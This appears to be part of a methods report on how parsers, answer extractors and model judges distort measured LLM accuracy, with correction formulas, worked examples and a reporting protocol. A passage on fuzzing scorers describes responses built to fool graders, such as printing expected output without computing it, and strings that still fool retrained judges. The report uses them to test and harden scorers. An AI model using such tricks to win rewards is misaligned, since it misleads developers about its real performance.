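The count should separate responses that a program repaired from those that were complete. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), fine-tuned models had to list medical terms in a structured format. With a limit of 900 tokens, only 9 of 11,691 outputs were unreadable, but the program had repaired another 2,233 that broke off early. With larger limits, 9 outputs were again unreadable, but repairs fell to 92. The failure rate alone would not have shown that almost a fifth of the first set was incomplete.

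### Score the saved responses again, strictly and leniently

Before applying a new scorer, evaluators can rerun the old one to confirm that it reproduces the original verdicts. Without this check, a difference in scores could come from a changed file or software version. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026), which compares ways of compressing the memory a model uses while generating text, reproduced every saved verdict for 6,714 responses. The researchers also wrote down their analysis plan before calculating any lenient scores. Strict extraction had failed on 227 test responses under one compression method and 256 under another, while lenient extraction failed on at most one. They concluded that the first method's lead under strict scoring depended on how they extracted the answers.

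If strict and lenient scoring show similar changes, answer format is unlikely to explain the result. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, repeated training on the same correct solutions left a model fragile, and later training reduced its strict score from 68.5 to 4.9 per cent. The lenient score collapsed too, so the model had lost much more than its ability to format answers.

If a strict and a lenient parser give different scores, the lenient score isn't automatically the better one. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tested a model that labels claims as true or false. A lenient parser cut the share of unreadable outputs from 58.3 to 1.9 per cent and raised measured accuracy from 85.68 to 90.17 per cent. But on true claims that stayed true after the researchers altered them, average accuracy fell from 79.05 to 71.50 per cent. The strict parser's figures evidently excluded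 unreadable outputs, and on these claims the model was wrong more often in the excluded outputs than in the rest.

A list of the changed verdicts is more useful than the new average for checking a parser correction. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) corrected its GSM8K parser, which changed 1,644 verdicts. It exported each of these responses with the old and new results and the reference answer, and reviewed the list before accepting the correction. Such a review can catch errors that a new rule introduces, but it misses any that the old and new rules share.

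### Read a blinded sample from each checkpoint

Only a reader can tell how many scoring errors every available scorer misses. To check for them, an evaluator can draw random samples of accepted and rejected responses from each checkpoint, mix them, and hide the verdicts and checkpoints from the reader. The reader should record each response's final answer before seeing the reference answer, as the annotators did in Chang and colleagues' study.

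Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and r the share of rejected answers that are right. The true accuracy is then:

a = m(1 − q) + (1 − m)r

The earlier model's score rose from 42.4 to 59.2 per cent because fine-tuning taught it to use a box. In a hypothetical check, a reader examines 100 accepted and 100 rejected responses from each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, 1 of the accepted answers is wrong and 31 of the rejected ones are right, which gives an accuracy of 0.424 × 0.99 + 0.576 × 0.31, or 59.8 per cent. After fine-tuning, 1 accepted answer is wrong and only 3 rejected ones are right, which gives 0.592 × 0.99 + 0.408 × 0.03, again 59.8 per cent, so the gain of 16.8 points disappears.

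The variance of this estimate is approximately:

m²q(1 − q)/n<sub>A</sub> + (1 − m)²r(1 − r)/n<sub>R</sub>

n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>R</sub> are the numbers of accepted and rejected responses that the reader examined. The 95 per cent margin is about 5.3 points before fine-tuning and 1.8 points after, so the corrected gain is zero, plus or minus about 5.6 points. This margin includes the uncertainty from reading only a sample of the responses, but not the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions. Reading 200 randomly chosen responses from the first checkpoint, without using the scorer, would have given a margin of 6.8 points for that checkpoint.

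Most of the uncertainty before fine-tuning comes from the rejected responses. Reading 170 of those and 30 accepted ones would reduce the margin to 4.3 points. But 30 accepted responses are too few to detect rare false positives. Even if all 30 were right, up to about 10 per cent of accepted answers could still be wrong.

The reader has to sample both checkpoints, because q and r depend on the model's accuracy even if the scorer's error rates don't change. Suppose a scorer accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones at both checkpoints. If the model is right half the time, 10 per cent of the rejected answers are right. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, that share rises to 31 per cent.

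### Correct the score from known error rates

If t and f are known, rearranging m = f + (t − f)a gives a different correction:

a = (m − f)/(t − f)

Before fine-tuning, the scorer accepts 70 per cent of correct answers (t) and 1 per cent of wrong ones (f), so a measured score of 42.4 per cent gives a corrected accuracy of (0.424 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.01) = 60 per cent. After fine-tuning, t is 98 per cent and f is still 1 per cent, so a measured score of 59.2 per cent gives (0.592 − 0.01)/(0.98 − 0.01) = 60 per cent again.

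The correction comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge classified pairs of items from different reviews as similar or dissimilar. It matched the known labels for 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, resampling the papers and both error rates, so that the confidence intervals included the uncertainty in the correction.

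That uncertainty can be large. If an estimate of t = 70 per cent comes from 100 correct answers, its error alone moves the corrected accuracy by about 8 points either way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the full variance, which in this report's notation is:

[m(1 − m)/N + a²t(1 − t)/n<sub>C</sub> + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/n<sub>W</sub>]/J²

N is the number of test questions, and n<sub>C</sub> and n<sub>W</sub> are the numbers of correct and wrong answers used to estimate t and f. With 500 questions and 100 answers of each kind, the margin is about 10 points before fine-tuning and 5 points after it. If the errors at the two checkpoints are independent, the corrected gain is zero, plus or minus 11 points. This range excludes the measured gain of 16.8 points, but it is too wide to detect a real gain of 5 points.

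Human labels are sometimes more useful on their own than for correcting a judge's verdicts. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one from the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, correcting a judge with equal error rates helps only if J exceeds about 0.71, even with unlimited test questions. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for correction to help on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

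### Estimate the error rates separately for each checkpoint

The correction can make a comparison worse if the developer estimates t and f once and uses them for both checkpoints. In the fine-tuning example, applying the original t of 70 per cent to the later score gives an estimated accuracy of 84.3 per cent, which increases the false gain from 16.8 to 24.3 percentage points.

Fiedler found the same problem with real answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge Mistral Large marked Gemma's answers much less reliably:

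| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ starts with the accuracy in a hand-labelled sample, then adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's average on all the responses and its average on that sample. The adjustment shrinks as J falls, so a poor judge has less influence on the estimate. PPI++ was the only method in the table to put Gemma ahead, but its interval did not include the true lead of 4.8 points.

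Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, both with confidence intervals. If J is low or the difference is large, researchers should make a weaker claim rather than choose the correction with the most attractive result. A small difference in J doesn't rule out a misleading comparison. On maths questions, where the interval for the difference included zero, shared error rates turned a true lead of 0.3 points into an apparent deficit of 8.9 points.

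No correction can recover the true rate from a judge that gives the same verdict every time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found no defects in a batch of conversations in which people confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't return a positive defect rate when the observed rate is zero.

### Test the scorer before training

If the scorer will also supply a reward, it needs testing on answers that a policy might learn to write. Xin's meaning-preserving rewrites test for false negatives. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many awkward inputs, can test for false positives as well. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to scorers for arithmetic, code and tool calls (structured instructions that a model sends to other software).

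Ray's program generates responses whose correctness is known in advance. Some arithmetic responses state the right number and then end with a different one, and some programs print the expected output without computing it. A faulty scorer and a stricter one mark each response, and the developer inspects the responses that only the faulty scorer accepts.

The faulty scorers accepted 83 per cent of wrong arithmetic answers, 87 per cent of wrong tool calls and 56 per cent of wrong programs, while the stricter ones accepted none. Ray had planted the faults and designed the responses to expose them, so these rates don't estimate how often ordinary scorers fail. Ray also tested three scorers built on existing open-source software:

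| Scorer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| SymPy, final answer only | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema (tool calls) | 0 of 80 | No correct answers tested | 0 of 80 |

The last column shows that jsonschema couldn't parse a single response, and without that column it would look flawless. All ten of Math-Verify's errors were on responses that mentioned the right value in prose without marking it as the final answer. Whether those responses deserve credit depends on whether the developer wants strict or lenient scoring.

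Adding checks to the arithmetic scorer one at a time showed how much each reduced false positives. Requiring a final-answer marker cut the false-positive rate from 83.3 to 23.3 per cent. Adding a check for contradictory answers caught no more false positives, and tightening the numerical tolerance then eliminated the remaining ones.

Ray also ran a simple search that kept and altered the response templates with the highest reward. The average reward from the faulty arithmetic scorer reached 0.967, but the strict scorer accepted only 15.4 per cent of the responses. Because the search used a fixed set of templates instead of a language model, it shows that the faults were easy to find in that set but does not show how quickly a trained policy would find them.

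### Split the change into format and content

A developer who has paired responses can calculate how much of a gain comes from problems on which the parser's success changed. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) developed this calculation in *The Calibration Floor* to study self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer. It works equally well for responses to the same problem before and after training.

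| Before | After | Part of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Content |
| Unreadable | Readable | Format gain, if the new answer is right |
| Readable | Unreadable | Format loss, if the old answer was right |
| Unreadable | Unreadable | None, since both count as wrong |

The content part is the share of all problems that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, counting only pairs in which both answers are readable. The total change equals the content part plus the format gain minus the format loss.

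When Qwen3.5-9B revised its answers to MMLU questions, its score rose by 14.5 points, but only 0.8 of those came from content and the rest from format. A gain in format can also hide a loss in content. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3.5-2B's score fell by 2.3 points after revision because it lost 5.3 points in content and gained 3 in format. Chen and colleagues studied 29 combinations of model and task. In the 12 where at least 5 per cent of the first answers were unreadable, the format part was usually larger than the content part.

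The split is arithmetically exact, but it doesn't prove what caused the change. If a model corrects both its reasoning and its format in the same revision, the split assigns that improvement to format. The content part also includes false gains from changes in notation.

Chen and colleagues examined this second problem by regrading the readable MATH answers with a computer algebra program. The program accepted about 28 per cent more of the readable pairs, but the content part stayed the same to three decimal places. The string comparison had been too strict with both the first and revised answers, so its errors cancelled out in the difference.

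Constrained re-extraction tests the role of format more directly. It keeps each response fixed, adds a phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):", and allows the model to produce only a valid option letter or, for numerical problems, only digits and a few related symbols. This made every answer readable and reduced Qwen3.5-9B's apparent gain on MMLU from 14.5 to 5.3 points.

Constrained re-extraction removed a median of 71 per cent of the gap between the total change and the content part in combinations where at least 8 per cent of the first answers had been unreadable. Chen and colleagues count eight such combinations, but their table lists six, with values from 55 to 85 per cent. The remaining 5.3 points on MMLU could be a real improvement that the split had assigned to format, or they could come from the added phrase, which gives the model another chance to choose an answer.

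### Compare the remedies and their new errors

Once a check has exposed a fault, the developer can change how the model answers or how the scorer marks it. Each repair can introduce errors of its own:

| Remedy | What it improves | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained output | Makes every answer readable | Forces a choice the model hadn't reached; excludes answers the permitted symbols can't express |
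| Second scorer for rejections | Recovers correct answers | Adds false positives and leaves existing ones in place |
| Model judge for every response | Recognises different wording and notation | May accept empty or stock responses |
| More unit tests | Catch more faulty programs | May reject valid alternative solutions |

Constrained output takes little compute when the response already exists. Chen and colleagues needed one or two seconds per response on a small desktop computer. The method is less suitable for answers such as algebraic expressions, and they didn't try it on MATH.

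Some developers ask for an answer without reasoning from the start, even though this lowered accuracy on GSM8K. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistic puzzles, reasoning text made answers harder to extract and used up time, and none of the top six teams kept it in their scoring runs. Lightly cleaning up the finished text avoids the loss of accuracy. It raised GLM-5.2's score from 30.5 to 45.0 and left runs that were already clean unchanged.

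A second scorer that rechecks rejected answers, such as TinyV, can greatly reduce a false gain even if it makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of the correct answers it rechecks and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. In the fine-tuning example, the two scores become 62.6 and 64.2 per cent. Both are above the true accuracy of 60 per cent, but the false gain shrinks from 16.8 to 1.7 points. This works only if the second scorer has the same error rates on both checkpoints.

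Using a more accurate scorer in training can help less than its accuracy suggests. The judge xVerify marked answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward raised the trained model's performance by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi report that combining rules with a judge in Huang and colleagues' experiment produced a 2.3-point gain but took 25.7 per cent more training time.

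Developers can train a judge to reject the responses that fooled it, but other responses may still fool it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. A new search then found other short strings that the improved judges accepted between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time.

Repairing the weakest unit test sets may be a better use of effort than expanding every set. Repairing the 18 weakest sets identified in Zhang's audit removed about half of the rewarded false positives. New tests need checking against both the reference solution and other valid solutions.

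### Report the scorer along with the score

There is no settled standard for reporting any of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for reinforcement learning with automated rewards, which asks researchers to report:

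- **The scorer:** its version, extraction settings and coverage, with the evaluation scorer described separately from the reward.
- **Its errors:** false-positive and false-negative rates, or J with an interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Researchers should also report invalid responses and try to fool any model judge.
- **Training:** a trusted measure of correctness beside the reward, the final and best checkpoints, pass@1 with pass@k, and the variation between random seeds.
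- **Evaluation:** more than one model family, random- and format-reward controls, checks for contamination, recent benchmarks, and results by problem and category.
- **Data:** audited reference answers, and the code and verdicts.

Measuring the error rates mostly takes human time. Reading 200 responses from each of two checkpoints, at two minutes each, would take about 13 hours. Estimating f from 100 wrong answers takes longer when the model is usually right, because the reader has to go through more responses to find them. At an accuracy of 60 per cent, finding 100 wrong answers takes about 250 randomly chosen responses.

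The training controls require far more compute. Adding one run with a random reward and one with a format reward raises the number of training runs from one to three. Repeating all three on a second model family makes six, and using three random seeds for each makes 18. A small laboratory could reasonably do this for a small model but not for a large one.

Other researchers need the full responses from both checkpoints, with the prompts and reference answers, to repeat the less demanding checks themselves. The verdicts alone are easy to release, but researchers can't apply a new scorer to a list of ones and zeros.
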